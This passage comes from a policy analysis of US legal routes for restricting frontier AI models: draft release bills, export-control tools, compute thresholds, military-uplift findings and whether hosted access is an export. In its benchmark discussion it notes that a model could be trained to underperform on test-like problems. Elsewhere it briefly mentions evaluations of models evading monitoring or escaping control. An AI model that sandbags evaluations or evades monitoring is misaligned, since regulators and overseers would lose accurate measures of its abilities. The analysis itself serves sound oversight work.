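| FRONTIER Act | Private verification organizations | In the July text, a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if passed | Introduced in the House in July and since revised |
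| MONITOR Act | Private verification organizations | No release without approval | Yes, if passed | Announced for introduction in the Senate on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet government standards, or a judgment that the model is unacceptably dangerous | Yes, if passed | House discussion draft |

FRONTIER's procedure comes closest to directly replacing the June letter. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) describes the version that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. That version covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers would have to hire a verification organization licensed by Commerce. The organization would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary.

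The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. A provisional order followed by a final one could therefore restrict the model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to renew the finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.

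The July text also builds a form of baseline into its definition of catastrophic risk. For weapons, the model must provide assistance "not otherwise publicly available" with a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The risk must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Lutnick might still have issued a provisional order on the evening of June 12 if he believed that the bypass exposed abilities no other model had. But at the hearing he would have had to answer Anthropic's evidence that eight other models could write the same exploit.

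The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had to legislate so that every company would have independent monitors. A license requirement lets the government act before a dangerous model is on the market. But every covered model, even a harmless one, would have to wait for approval, which was also the main drawback of the January 2025 rule.

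The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Its broad power to block models that seem unacceptably dangerous might cover a finding that a model improves military logistics, depending on how officials wrote the standards. FRONTIER's July definition of catastrophic risk clearly would not cover a better resupply plan, because it includes only help with the listed weapons, serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control.

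SAFE is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, because Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER bill. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who sponsors SAFE, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that developers should "show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used.

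Since BIS is also part of Commerce, none of these bills would move the decision to a different department. FRONTIER would create a new under secretary to license the verification organizations, but the Commerce Secretary would still sign the emergency orders. Keeping the power in Commerce makes some practical sense, because CAISI is there and already has testers. It also means that an official suspected of favoring one company under export law could face the same suspicion under a release law. Written findings and court review would at least give a company that suspected favoritism a way to test the suspicion.

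### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent security finding led to restrictions without any publicly known export order. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep online communications secure. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, the lasting fix is to switch to newer standards based on different principles. Both companies plan to switch their own systems by the first half of 2027.

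They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency, in its own public warning, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

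The companies mention no export order in their statement. Is-informed letters are private, so Commerce may have sent one that nobody has disclosed. If it sent none, the case is good evidence that a serious finding can reach officials and lead to restricted access without export law. Nationality would also have been a poor test here, because an American thief who can break a bank's encryption is as dangerous to its customers as a foreign one.

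The case is weaker evidence for a release law, since the companies acted without one. They depend on the same encryption as everyone else and had their own reasons to keep attackers from learning the methods. A third company might have published its discovery or told nobody. The July version of FRONTIER would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models used only internally, so officials would not have had to rely on companies to volunteer the information.

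### How long a statute might take

Supporters of export law reply that it already exists, which is a strong practical advantage. Commerce got two models switched off within hours in June, while the sponsors of a release law are still revising drafts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The same week, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found three more AI proposals in the Senate, none with a timetable for a vote. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

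*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that FRONTIER took only seven weeks to go from discussion draft to introduced bill. But passing a bill is much harder than introducing one, and one of FRONTIER's supporters called passage "a pretty heavy lift" in comments published by Capitol Releases. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, two and a half years after Fable 5 came out. SAFE's emergency powers would start almost immediately, however, so the delay is a weaker objection to a release law used only for emergencies.

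The government could rely on export law until a release law is ready, but this might last longer than intended. If officials can get a company to limit a release by asking, they have little reason to request a law that would make them publish their findings and defend them at a hearing.

Congress would also have to decide what happens to export orders once it passes a release law. The July text of FRONTIER made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In a case about cyber weapons, Commerce could not have used an export letter to avoid the hearing, although it might have argued that its concern was diversion to foreign military intelligence. The clause would not have affected the logistics model, because a gain in conventional military planning is outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. Officials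 who wanted to act on that gain would still have had to use export law.

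## Can a test result serve as the legal trigger?

Until Congress passes a law on model releases, an official who learns that a model improves military planning has to use export law to act on that evidence. The evidence could be relevant under several parts of export law, but in each case officials decide whether to act. No current rule imposes a restriction based on a test result alone.

### Five legal routes

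Officials could try to restrict the hypothetical logistics model in any of these ways:

| Route | What officials must show | Who decides | Speed | Are the criteria public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control-list entry | A national security or foreign policy reason, and a description that companies can apply | BIS, usually after consulting other departments | Can take effect on publication, but drafting often takes months | Yes |
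| Temporary 0Y521 entry | At least a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States, or a foreign policy reason | Commerce, if Defense and State concur | Can take effect on publication; lapses after a year unless BIS extends it | Yes, though BIS need not publish its evidence |
| Emerging-technology process | That the technology is essential to national security | Several departments, led by the President; Commerce then sets the controls | Slow, because the process includes public comment | Partly |
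| End-use letter | An unacceptable risk of diversion to certain foreign military-intelligence users or uses | BIS | The day the letter arrives | No |
| Munitions listing | A critical military or intelligence advantage, or performance equal to that of a listed weapon | State, if Defense concurs | Eight months in one recent case | Yes |

BIS can add an ordinary entry faster than the history of the January 2025 rule suggests. ECRA exempts the bureau's rules from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delayed effective date. The slow part is writing a description that covers the dangerous items but not the harmless ones.

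ECRA requires public comment in the emerging-technology process, which was one of Commerce Secretary Lutnick's two grounds in June 2026. Of the five routes, only this one imposes a real duty to act. Once the departments have identified a technology, the Secretary "shall establish appropriate controls", in the text that FindLaw reproduces, and must normally require a license at least for countries under a US embargo. But the Secretary need not require a license when an American company sells a finished product that it generally makes available to its customers, which might describe most commercial AI models.

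The departments must weigh foreign progress and a control's likely effect before they identify a technology, so the logistics model's small gain over the open-weight model would count against controlling it.

A munitions listing would be the most drastic choice. ECRA expressly preserves the State Department's power to designate munitions, so State could list a model even if Commerce disagreed. But listing normally means amending a published regulation. When the State Department (2025) published amendments on January 17, 2025, it invited comments until March and set September 15 as the effective date. A listed logistics model would come under the ITAR, which regulates arms exports, so a supermarket chain would need permission to run it in Spain.

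The temporary 0Y521 category is the best fit for a finding of military uplift, because its legal standard is already about military advantage. Under eCFR's *Regional stability*, Commerce can use it for an item that appears nowhere else on the control list. Because advantage is comparative, a model gives an American headquarters little advantage over a foreign one that can download a model almost as good. On a natural reading, then, the 6-point gain over the open-weight model matters more than the 24-point gain over internet search. BIS has never said how large an advantage must be to count as significant.

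BIS can also identify a 0Y521 item by model number instead of describing a whole class. In November 2015 it listed one material by name, "XBS Epoxy", which is designed to hide sensitive components from X-ray and terahertz imaging. A 0Y521 entry could name one AI model in the same way. This would give officials much of the precision of an is-informed letter, with a public text and the agreement of two other departments.

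The finding could matter again when a company applied for a license. For 0Y521 items, reviewers consider whether an export could add to any country's military capabilities in a way that would destabilize a region's military balance. A study of how much the model helps supply officers is plainly relevant to that question. The regulation did not apply this criterion to the model weights covered by the January 2025 rule, although those weights appeared in the same part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

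The main drawback of a 0Y521 entry is that it generally means a license requirement for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. A French hospital group or a Japanese shipping company that wanted a copy of the logistics model's weights would have to apply for a license.

### Which departments have to agree

The Defense Department is the obvious judge of whether 24 more workable plans in 100 would matter to a brigade. It must agree to a 0Y521 entry or a munitions listing, and it helps identify emerging technologies. An is-informed letter is the fastest route, but it does not need the department's formal approval, as Under Secretary Kessler told Congress. Officials are therefore least obliged to consult people who know military work when they use this route.

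State runs the munitions list and has to agree to a 0Y521 entry. It also proposes controls to other governments, mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Under the emerging-technology section, State must propose controls on every technology the departments identify. If the other governments haven't adopted a proposed control after three years, American officials may decide whether to keep it unilaterally.

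The Energy Department runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, so it could assess a model's help with weapon design better than anyone else in government, but it would have little to add on road resupply. It takes part in the emerging-technology process, but Commerce needs its concurrence for a 0Y521 entry only where officials think it appropriate.

An executive order from 1995 lets all three departments review license applications. A department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to higher committees and ultimately to the President. When an application concerns an identified emerging technology, the Commerce Secretary must also consider what the Director of National Intelligence reports about the threat. The section that sets this requirement has no similar one for results from the government's AI testers, although the Director could pass them on.

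### The satellite-image software of 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the 0Y521 category for AI software once. Its rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), took effect on January 6, the day it was published. It required a license for every destination except Canada, and the only license exception was for US government agencies. BIS took comments for the next two months, while the control was in force.

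The software trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model that is good at recognizing patterns in images, to find objects in satellite pictures or in three-dimensional maps of a surface. BIS controlled it only if it did all of the following:

1. It gives the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or house, and examples of other things.
2. It adjusts the marked examples of the object for differences in scale, color and rotation.
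3. It trains the network to detect the object from both kinds of examples.
4. It uses the trained network to identify objects by matching their rotational patterns.

A developer could check its product against this list in an afternoon. But the list covers only what the software does, not how well it does it. A program that found 60% of missile launchers and met all four conditions would have needed a license under this entry, while one that found 95% but didn't adjust for rotation would not. BIS wrote that such items "may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage" but published no test to support that.

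This control was a temporary measure of a kind that BIS created in 2012 to act quickly on items that no existing entry covered. *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), by the law firm Akin Gump, stressed that the control was not one of the emerging-technology controls that BIS was then studying for AI. The case therefore does not show that the emerging-technology process has worked for AI.

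A 0Y521 entry lapses after one year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed the control to a multilateral body. Any further extension requires the Under Secretary to determine that it serves national security or foreign policy. The government proposed the control to Wassenaar within the first year. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. BIS extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022.

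The control seems to have lapsed a year later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the software becomes EAR99 on January 6, 2023, unless BIS reissues the entry or moves the software to another one. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the same table checked in June 2026, has the same date and no amendment after January 2022. The old entry is still printed there, which could easily mislead a reader who overlooks the date.

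This case suggests that BIS can restrict software within a day once officials agree on a description, but may struggle to make the restriction last. Because of the pandemic, it is poor evidence that other governments would refuse to adopt such a control. For an AI model, a one-year limit might even be an advantage. Free models improve so quickly that a finding made in January could be wrong by December, and officials would have to review the evidence before extending the control.

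The four-part description would be hard to copy for a general-purpose model. The satellite software performed one task in a fixed series of steps. A general-purpose model has no separate part for military logistics that BIS could describe, and an entry for "software able to plan the resupply of a brigade" would cover nearly every capable model on the market. BIS would have to name the model or set a limit on either training compute or measured performance.

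### Measured performance as a legal condition

Export law already bases license requirements for some other goods on measured performance. Some thermal cameras need a license for nearly every country if they record more than 60 frames per second. For slower cameras, the requirements depend partly on whether the sensor has more than 111,000 elements. Frame rate and element count are test results in a sense, and exporters have worked with these thresholds for years.

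Two laboratories that measure a camera's frame rate should get the same number, whoever later uses the camera. Uplift, however, depends on the model, the people using it and the tools they would otherwise have. With the same weights, the logistics model could add 24 points for junior officers, 5 for experienced ones and nothing for a staff that already uses a similar model.

BIS could avoid this problem by using a benchmark in which the model works alone. A rule might cover any model that solves at least 70% of 200 secret resupply problems. Every developer would face the same test, and a government laboratory could run it in hours. But the score would measure the model's skill, not how much it helps a user, and a skilled model may add little for someone who has other good tools. Developers could also train a model to do badly on problems that resemble the test, or fail to bring out its best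 performance. Keeping the problems secret makes cheating harder, but companies would also find it harder to predict their results.

A benchmark is more useful for deciding which models to test in an uplift study than as a legal trigger. A high score would lead to a study with human participants, and officials would consider its results before imposing a restriction. This process takes longer than a single test, but few developers would have to pay for the expensive human study.

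### How well does training compute stand in for ability?

New figures from Anthropic have weakened an argument that supporters of the January 2025 rule could make, that training compute is a simpler trigger because a developer can count operations without testing anyone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The weights rule set its threshold at 10^26, so most of those models would probably have escaped it even if BIS had kept and enforced it.

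The figures appear to include training after the initial phase, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. This matters because the January 2025 rule also counted later training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for the possibility that Mythos and Fable used more. So the disclosure does not show that the rule would have missed the two models that officials restricted in June.

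IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said a regulatory threshold of 10^26 training FLOPs alone could miss highly capable models, and that the company has recommended 10^25 since June. He also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible, although Anthropic also benefits commercially from a reputation for efficient training.

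A lower threshold will not stay accurate for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that took different tests on a common scale and uses it to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 by January 2027, which is well below Anthropic's proposed limit. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would therefore make up for only about 15 months of progress. The real rate surely varies by skill, and nobody has measured it for military logistics.

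The way developers use their compute also matters. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the initial phase of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149. Comparisons between the two companies are rough because they measure loss on different data, but the figures show that later training can add a lot of ability that a measure of the initial phase would miss. An operation count includes the later training but doesn't measure what the model learned from it.

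The number of models above any fixed threshold for training compute keeps growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, concludes that regulators will have to handle many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time.

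A higher threshold would keep the workload manageable, while the lower one that Anthropic recommends would miss fewer efficient models, and no single number can do both. Epoch still calls compute a useful proxy for ability, which is surely right when the differences in compute are large. For example, a developer that trained a model with 10^22 operations is very unlikely to have a rival to Fable 5. Compute is much less reliable for comparing two models just on either side of a legal limit, which is where a company most needs to know whether it has to apply for a license.

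*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposed a sensible compromise before most of this evidence existed. It argues that regulators should use compute to identify models that may be risky, then use evaluations and risk assessments to choose precautions. Under that approach, a model above the compute limit would need testing, but exceeding the limit would not by itself justify an export restriction. Anthropic's latest proposal relies even less on compute. It combines tests of finished models with evidence about whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to developing their successors.

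### What officials would need in a finding

"The model gives significant help with military planning" would be useless as a legal condition, because a developer could not tell whether it applied. To support an order, a finding has to specify at least the following:

| Element | A usable version for the logistics model | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Plan the resupply of a brigade over a damaged road network in four hours | Officials may restrict the model for air resupply, which nobody tested |
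| User | Junior logistics officers with two weeks' practice on the model | A null result for beginners may hide a large gain for trained staff |
| Baseline | Search, ordinary planning software and the best open-weight model on a stated date | The order may withhold help that the user can get free |
| Size of effect | The gain in workable plans per 100, with its margin of error | A gain that arose by chance may look like a real one |

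It should also identify the model version and state whether its safeguards were on. Otherwise, if the developer changed the model, nobody would know whether the finding still applied.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model is restricted. Suppose a rule restricts a model when it adds at least 10 workable plans per 100, measured at the lower end of the 95% interval. Compared with internet search, the logistics model added 24 points with a margin of about 13, so the lower end is about 11 and the rule applies. Compared with the open-weight model, it added 6 points with a margin of about 14, so the lower end is about −8 and the developer is free to export. Both results come from the same 300 officers on the same afternoon. If the rule didn't specify the baseline, whoever wrote the report could decide the outcome by choosing one.

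Detecting small gains also requires large, expensive studies. For an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 48 to 54 workable plans in 100, evaluators would need about 1,080 officers in each of two groups. For an increase from 48 to 68, they would need about 90 in each. A legal threshold based on uplift could therefore work for large effects, but for small ones officials would have to either act on weaker evidence or wait for a study that nobody is likely to fund.

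NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, may soon have an official method for such studies. It is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for superintelligence, and NIST calls the center CAISSI in its latest notices. A common method would help evaluators produce results that officials can compare, but deciding how much uplift justifies a restriction is a separate, political choice.

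### What the government's testers publish

The government has people who could carry out a military study. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a group of experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health who test models for national security risks. CAISI now leads the group. In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

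Neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute is known to have published a measurement of uplift in logistics, targeting or battle planning. The British institute's public work on dangerous abilities has mainly covered cyber operations, biology, chemistry and whether models might escape human control. NIST has recently published notices about GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Assessments of those models could help establish what freely available models can already do, a baseline that any finding about an American model would need.

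Some test results may be hidden from the public. Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, reported on June 9 that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop releasing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. CAISI clearly continued to publish some results, since Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only in August. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have relaxed it. If CAISI has found that an American model greatly helps military planners, secrecy could be justified, but other developers couldn't learn what result to avoid.

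No rule obliges BIS to act on anything CAISI finds. BIS may send an end-use letter, and Commerce may propose a 0Y521 entry, but the law requires neither. The duty in the emerging-technology section begins only after the departments have identified a technology, and they have no deadline for considering a particular test. They may use public and classified information to identify a technology, so a CAISI report could inform that decision. When Kessler told Congress that risk analysis was CAISI's job, he was describing how the department divides its work, and he cited no rule that connects the two offices.

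Commerce could link test results to export restrictions without a new statute. It could require CAISI to send BIS any finding of military uplift above a stated size, and require BIS to respond within ten days, for instance, with either a restriction or a written reason for not imposing one. Officials would keep their discretion, whereas an automatic restriction would be riskier because one badly designed study could take a harmless model off foreign markets.

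### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is legal. Lutnick's letter left unclear whether Commerce may use the emerging-technology section against a model before the departments have identified the technology, and a court could decide that. BIS could also publish a 0Y521 entry covering any model that exceeds a set score on a named test. If Defense and State agreed to the entry and it survived a challenge, it would show that export law can accommodate a measured finding.

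An experiment could help show whether the measurements are reliable enough for a test result to serve as the legal trigger. Two independent teams would test the same ten models using the same written method, the same kind of officers and the same open-weight baseline, without seeing each other's results. Each team would classify every model as above or below a threshold chosen in advance. If they agreed about nine or ten of the models, a company could reasonably accept the test as a legal condition. If they disagreed about four, the result would depend too much on who ran the study, and officials should treat it only as one piece of evidence. The experiment should also record the number of operations used to train each model. If a simple compute limit classified the models about as well as the tests with officers, the government could use that limit and avoid the cost of recruiting officers.

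## Is giving a foreigner access to a hosted model an export?

However reliable a finding of military uplift is, export controls can restrict foreigners' use of the model only if the law covers the way they use it. Most users of the strongest closed-weight models never receive the weights. A foreign supply officer who wants help from the hypothetical logistics model can open an account, send a request to a server in Ohio and read the plan that comes back. If this exchange isn't an export, a license requirement would keep the developer from sending him the weights, but he doesn't need them and could still use the model through his account.

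Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2026 order against Anthropic depended on treating a foreigner's access to a hosted model as an export. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that by that logic, once a model is under export control, giving any foreigner access to it, in the United States or abroad, counts as an export. But BIS had told companies since 2009 that letting foreigners use software on American servers did not count as exporting the software.

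### Three cases

ECRA defines both ordinary and deemed exports, so Commerce can't freely change their meaning by regulation. An ordinary export must involve an item, meaning a commodity, software or technology, and a service is none of these. A deemed export must involve a release of technology or source code.

Under the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either one in a spoken or written exchange. Technology is, roughly, information necessary to develop, produce or use something. The regulations list "models" as one form of technology. But Mayer Brown traces that word to 1996 at the latest, so its drafters could not have had a system like Fable 5 in mind.

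If the developer copies its weights to a server in Brazil, that is an export because the file has left the country, even if the developer owns the server and no Brazilian opens the file. The EAR make an exception for some files that stay encrypted from sender to recipient. The export usually doesn't need a license, though, because BIS deleted the control-list entry for weights.

Suppose an Indian engineer works on the weights in the developer's California office. Nothing leaves the country, so this can only be a deemed export. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. BIS classified weights as technology in January 2025, and according to Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release. A developer could object that weights resemble object code, since they are numbers that only a computer can use. If a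 court agreed, the engineer would need no license, although sending the same file to Brazil would still be an export. The government has the better argument, because an engineer who can copy and retrain the weights has received far more than someone who runs a finished program. An engineer who only types questions into the model is in much the same position as a customer.

The hardest case is a user in Lisbon who sends a prompt to the server in Ohio. The user receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. If the answer contained controlled technology, such as instructions for making a listed missile part, sending it could be an export of that technology. But if the user asks for a recipe, only the recipe leaves the country.

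### What BIS told cloud companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes advisory opinions, which answer companies' questions about how the rules apply to them. In a January 2009 opinion, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Sending the customer controlled software or an unpublished technical manual would be an export. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

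BIS also warned that section 744.6 of the regulations limits what Americans may do for certain foreign weapons programs, including providing services that involve no item subject to the EAR. A cloud provider would therefore need a license if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that its service would directly assist, for example, a chemical weapons program.

The next opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", dealt with foreign technicians who maintain a provider's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinions*, an archived web page, dates it to January 11, 2011. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) explains that because the provider was not exporting anything to its customers, letting these technicians monitor and maintain the system was not a deemed export. This reasoning covered the customers' data on the servers, but a technician's access to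 other controlled software or technology could still require a license, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. An AI developer's weights are its own property, so the opinion is of little help to it in the case of the engineer in California.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) is the opinion closest to hosted AI. A company had asked about an online store whose customers used programs on the store's server instead of downloading them. BIS reasoned that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. It found no basis for requiring a license, even though the question concerned restricted encryption programs and foreign government users. It left open whether technology might be exported in such an exchange.

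Lutnick departed from this approach in two ways. He treated remote access to a model as a release, and he made the model itself the controlled item. Mayer Brown says the government had never controlled a model itself before, since the January 2025 rule covered only weights. He also didn't identify any product that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although information must be needed for such a purpose to count as "technology".

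His reading also creates obligations for companies other than the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses to look for internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to a restricted model. If an Ohio manufacturer's sales software sent its Toronto staff's questions to Fable 5, the manufacturer might be exporting even if none of its employees had opened an Anthropic account.

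### The best case for the government

Commerce can argue that the 2014 opinion concerned a different kind of product and was too literal even then. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that a foreigner who uses a photo editor on an American server uses it as if he had installed it at home, apart from a slight delay. The argument is stronger for a large model, because few users could run the weights on their own computers. If the officer's staff produces 54 workable plans in 100 through an account, it gets the whole military benefit without a copy of the weights.

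Hosted access can also help a rival build a similar model. In distillation, a company asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories did this. The danger depends heavily on how many answers are collected. Someone who asks 20 questions a day collects 7,300 answers in a year, while a laboratory with 20,000 accounts asking at that rate collects 146 million. Distillation is therefore a good reason to restrict such a laboratory's access, but not a hospital's.

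Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology. The 2014 opinion leaves room for this, and the question could matter in practice, because models from four developers all produced some export-controlled technical data in the Law Reform Institute's tests. A company could cite BIS's 2009 opinion that a provider is not the exporter of data its customers generate. However, BIS had been told that the provider in that case could not see what its customers were running. An AI developer's own model writes the answer, and the developer often screens the request, so the 2009 opinion is a weak defense for a developer whose model sends controlled missile data to someone abroad.

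The theory would still cover only answers with controlled content. A resupply plan is not information needed to make or use a listed item, so the foreign officer could keep asking for plans. Working exploit code is a better candidate because the Commerce Control List already includes some technology for developing intrusion software. Lutnick, however, restricted every answer from the two models, even those with no controlled content.

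The government's best legal ground is section 744.6, which can apply whether or not a prompt is an export. In 2021 BIS extended the section to Americans' support for military-intelligence users and uses in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes performing a service that the provider knows may assist or benefit them. BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs a license because an activity could involve such support. Commerce could have used this power to require a license before Anthropic served Russia's GRU. BIS said in its 2009 opinion that a cloud service outside the EAR could still fall under the section.

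Lutnick instead cited section 744.22, which concerns exports and other transfers of items. Even section 744.6 would have been a weak basis for his whole order. It could justify blocking known intelligence officers, and perhaps requiring identity checks if there was evidence that they were using false names. Letting a French nurse use Fable 5, or a Canadian engineer repair it, is much harder to describe as support for a foreign intelligence service.

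BIS could extend the same power to conventional military uplift. In December 2022 Congress broadened the part of ECRA that authorizes section 744.6 from foreign military-intelligence services to foreign military, security and intelligence services. In July 2024 BIS proposed rules that would require Americans to get a license before supporting the armed forces of China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A final rule of this kind could cover help for a Chinese brigade's supply staff, which section 744.22 does not cover, and officials would not have to prove that answering a prompt is an export.

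### The best case against it

Opponents can argue from the ordinary meaning of the definitions that hosted access is not an export. A model that stays in Ohio has not been shipped or sent out of the country, and a user who sees only its answers has not inspected its technology. BIS explained when it revised the definitions in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model.

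The exclusion of object code also weakens the distillation argument. Giving a foreigner in the United States object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to something like the source code. Harvard Law Review argues that if BIS disregards that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distilling a model should turn ordinary use into a release. Distillation may be far more practical than reverse engineering a large program, but Commerce would need to explain why that difference changes the meaning of "release", and Lutnick's letter contained no such explanation.

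Companies have also built their businesses on the older view. Under that view, which Wiley summarizes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, there was no export if foreigners could use hosted software but could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. All three opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June 2026. They are not binding law, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. Still, an agency that wants to punish a company for following its published advice will have trouble showing that the company had fair warning.

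BIS itself was more cautious in November 2026. Its rule on rented chips requires a license to ship the chips, so BIS did not have to call the rental an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the older position without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies, so the agency may be preparing a broader claim.

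The opponents have the better argument on the wording of the law. Commerce has good authority over weights that leave the country, answers that contain controlled technology, and services for foreign military intelligence. It has much weaker authority to treat every foreigner's conversation with a model as an export of the model.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On January 12, 2026, the House passed a bill that would give Commerce the missing power. The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities covered by ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, records a vote of 369 to 22 and lists the bill as before the Senate Banking Committee. A June 2026 copy of Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* lists no action after January 13. There is no public sign that the Senate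 has since passed the bill, which will lapse when this Congress ends unless it is enacted.

The House definition covers a foreign person who uses an item through any network connection from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. It could apply even to a Canadian in Boston who uses a model hosted in Ohio. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

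Four senators, two from each party, had introduced a narrower *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that December. It would cover only items on the Commerce Control List, and only users outside the United States who are tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. They would also have to be using a cloud infrastructure service, which provides rented computing resources rather than a finished application. The power would expire after ten years.

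| Use from abroad | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian hospital sends prompts to a hosted model | Covered if the Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk | Not covered |
| A Chinese company sends prompts to the same model | Covered on the same condition | Probably not covered, because the company is using an application |
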